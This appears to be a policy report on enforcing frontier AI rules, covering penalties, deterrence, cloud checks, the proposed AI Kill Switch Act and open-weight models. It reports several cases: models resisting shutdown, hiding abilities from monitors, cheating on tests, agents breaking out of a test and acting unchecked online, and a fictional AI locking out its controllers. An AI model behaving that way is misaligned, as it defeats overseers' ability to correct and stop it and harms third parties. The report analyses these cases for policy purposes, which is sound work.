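When a developer rents computing power, the cloud provider has a record of it. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required providers to identify any customer that bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about the customer's purpose, and keep the ability to shut down the customer's work. The three state laws enacted since then impose none of these duties.

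The US Commerce Department proposed a similar federal rule in January 2024. It would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions.

Such checks would work best against large training runs. In training, H100 chips reach only about 40 percent of their peak speed, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 of them for 100 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million, and few providers would overlook a customer that size. But someone who had stolen a finished model might need only 16 chips to run it, at less than $800 a day, and would look like an ordinary small customer. The largest developers also own many of their data centres,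 so they could train a model without a cloud provider noticing.

### The FTC and an old consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no frontier AI statute to enforce, but federal law has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

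Deception would be easier for the FTC to prove than unfairness. If a company advertised a safeguard that was not running, the FTC would not have to prove how dangerous the model was. To prove unfairness, it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. That test is hard to apply to the break-ins, because the known victims were other organisations.

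The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this consumer law. It obtains an order and then seeks penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. The orders can also directly stop the use of AI. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The law may therefore do more to stop a model than SB 53 can. But since the president can now fire the FTC's commissioners at will, the White House can largely decide whether the agency uses it.

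### Maximum penalties

| Law | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | From 1 January 2027 |
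| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |

The EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Act's better-known maximum of 7 percent applies to prohibited AI practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation, rather than to the general duties of model developers. New York and Illinois will also charge $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement. That is $365,000 a year, a negligible amount for any large developer.

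California and New York both started with higher maximum penalties. California's legislators cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original text allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Under Article 101, the EU can also fine a company for obstructing an investigation by refusing documents, giving misleading answers or denying the Commission access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). This matters because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Under the state laws, a company that withheld a damaging report would risk the same $1 million penalty as for the breach it was hiding.

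### When does a fine deter?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

probability of detection × fine > gain from the breach

Here "detection" includes proving the breach. Suppose a developer can earn an extra €500 million by releasing a model before finishing the required safety work, and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught. To make early release unprofitable on average, the fine must exceed €500 million / 0.5 = €1 billion.

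For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent is €1.2 billion. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is €600 million, which exceeds the gain from releasing early. Under SB 53, the expected penalty for one violation is $500,000, about a thousandth of the gain. Better detection wouldn't make the penalty exceed the gain, because even a company certain to be caught would pay only $1 million.

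The state laws don't define what counts as one violation, so an attorney general could try to count every day or every missing document separately. Reaching €1 billion in penalties would take more than a thousand violations. The state penalties are better suited to embarrassing a company into publishing its documents than to making a dangerous release unprofitable.

The EU's fine is also a weaker deterrent than it looks. With a gain of €500 million and a fine of €1,200 million, the break-even chance of detection is about 42 percent, not far below the assumed 50 percent. The maximum fine falls with turnover. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion would pay at most €300 million, so it would still profit from a breach that gained it €500 million, even if the Commission caught every breach.

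Delay weakens the fine further. The Commission opened its case about Google's Android system in April 2015 and imposed a fine in July 2018. If a company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, €1.2 billion in three years is worth about €900 million today. Half of that is €450 million, so the early release is profitable again. A small enforcement team therefore weakens deterrence both by catching fewer companies and by taking longer to fine them.

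### Costs a company can't simply pay

A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but it can't do the same with an injunction, because a judge can keep raising the penalty for disobedience until the company complies, or jail the executives responsible. California's law specifically lets a judge protect a safety researcher who warned about a release, but it has no similar provision for stopping the release itself.

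A suspension can also cost far more than a fine. The company with a turnover of €40 billion takes in about €110 million a day. If a stop order shut down all its models, the company would lose as much revenue in five days as the early release earned.

Personal liability changes the incentives of the people who make the decision. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem and had not. The same approach would suit an executive who approved a release without a required test. It would be a poor fit for honest disagreements about risk, since executives who feared prison might stop writing down their doubts. The penalties in the table apply to companies, not to their executives.

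Losing a licence can destroy a company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 85,000 employees, gave up its right to audit listed companies after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice in the Enron case. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Regulators often hesitate to use such a drastic penalty, and it won't deter companies that don't expect it to be used. A licence for one model would be easier to revoke than a licence for the whole company. Frontier developers in the United States have neither kind of licence.

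### What stopping a model takes

Penalties work on a company's decisions. If a model is already doing damage, someone also has to be able to switch it off.

| Where the weights are | Who can stop the model | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer, usually within minutes | Answers and code that users already have |
| A cloud partner's or customer's servers | The host, if a contract or order requires it | Copies on isolated networks, such as military ones |
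| A thief's servers | Police, if they can find the servers | Hidden copies |
| Published for download | Nobody | Every copy that anyone has kept |

A developer can easily switch off a model it hosts, but it may be slow to notice that it needs to. In the July incident, OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to Lieu's office. An agent may also have started programs on other people's computers, and these can keep running after the developer shuts the model down.

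Copies are hard to contain because a model is only a file. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. A thief could copy it to a single drive in less than two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown requests, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already made.

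A developer that releases a model's weights deliberately gives up the ability to stop it. Users can remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training, and the developer can't install a better filter on their machines. A government can order websites to delete the files and cloud companies not to run them, which would stop most lawful businesses but not someone with a copy and their own chips. Detection and enforcement therefore have to work before publication, and the fine has to be large enough to deter the company from publishing.

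### The AI Kill Switch Act

California considered requiring kill switches but left them out of SB 53, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, took up the idea in Congress. Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would cover models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

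These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules and would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

The department could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

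- a model or person sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million
- a model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from the model could afford to resist for a while, although the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene.

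The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", even though lawmakers cited the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, as a reason for the bill. The government could argue that the test ended when the model escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as work "in a controlled environment". Congress would do better to exclude only incidents that stay within the test environment.

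The last kind of incident has the opposite problem, because the definition requires no harm and models often pursue goals that their developers did not intend, for instance by cheating on a programming task. The department's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown over a faked test result, but a hostile official would nearly always have an excuse to open a case.

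TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a different concern, that businesses could lose a model they depend on if the government switches it off. The bill partly addresses this by mentioning backup systems and requiring the developer to notify users. A hospital, for example, would still need a fallback it had tested beforehand.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. The piece objects that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". But the scenario shows why a switch that runs on the same servers as the model is not enough, so operators would need a separate way to cut the power or the network. Such a switch would also attract attackers, who could use it to take down every service built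 on the model. Requiring several people to approve its use would be a better response to that risk than having no switch.

The bill would do little about open-weight models. It applies to companies that offer a model through an interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", which may not cover a company that only publishes a model's files. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu's argument for passing it in 2026 was about "advanced closed-weight models". The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

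### When close substitutes can be downloaded

Many American companies already use models that no American order could recall. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

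Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that American restrictions speed up the shift to Chinese models. They report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so its figures overstate the shift in the whole market.

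They also note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic, and they say this was not a coincidence. But training such a model takes much longer than a day, so the order affected, at most, when Z.ai released the model and how it advertised it.

A domestic limit is worth most for abilities that only the newest models have, and its value falls as other models catch up. Suppose a hosted model would help attackers do $100 million of damage a month, and a downloadable one would help them do $80 million. Blocking the hosted model prevents only $20 million of damage a month, so the block is a mistake if lawful users lose more than that. If the nearest substitute is instead six months away, the same block prevents $600 million of damage over that period and gives defenders time to fix their systems.

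The availability of a substitute model matters much less if the danger comes from the developer's own use of its model. If a company's agents break into other organisations during a test, stopping the agents prevents that harm even if anyone can download a similar model from China.

Governments have only partial control over foreign open models. The EU's rules on systemic risk apply to open-weight models too, but a fine of 3 percent would do little to deter a developer with no staff or assets in Europe. The House chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would reduce the government's dependence on them, and contractors would probably comply, but criminals would not. The chairs also want to build up American open models, which would give companies a domestic alternative but encourage the release of models that the government could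 never recall.
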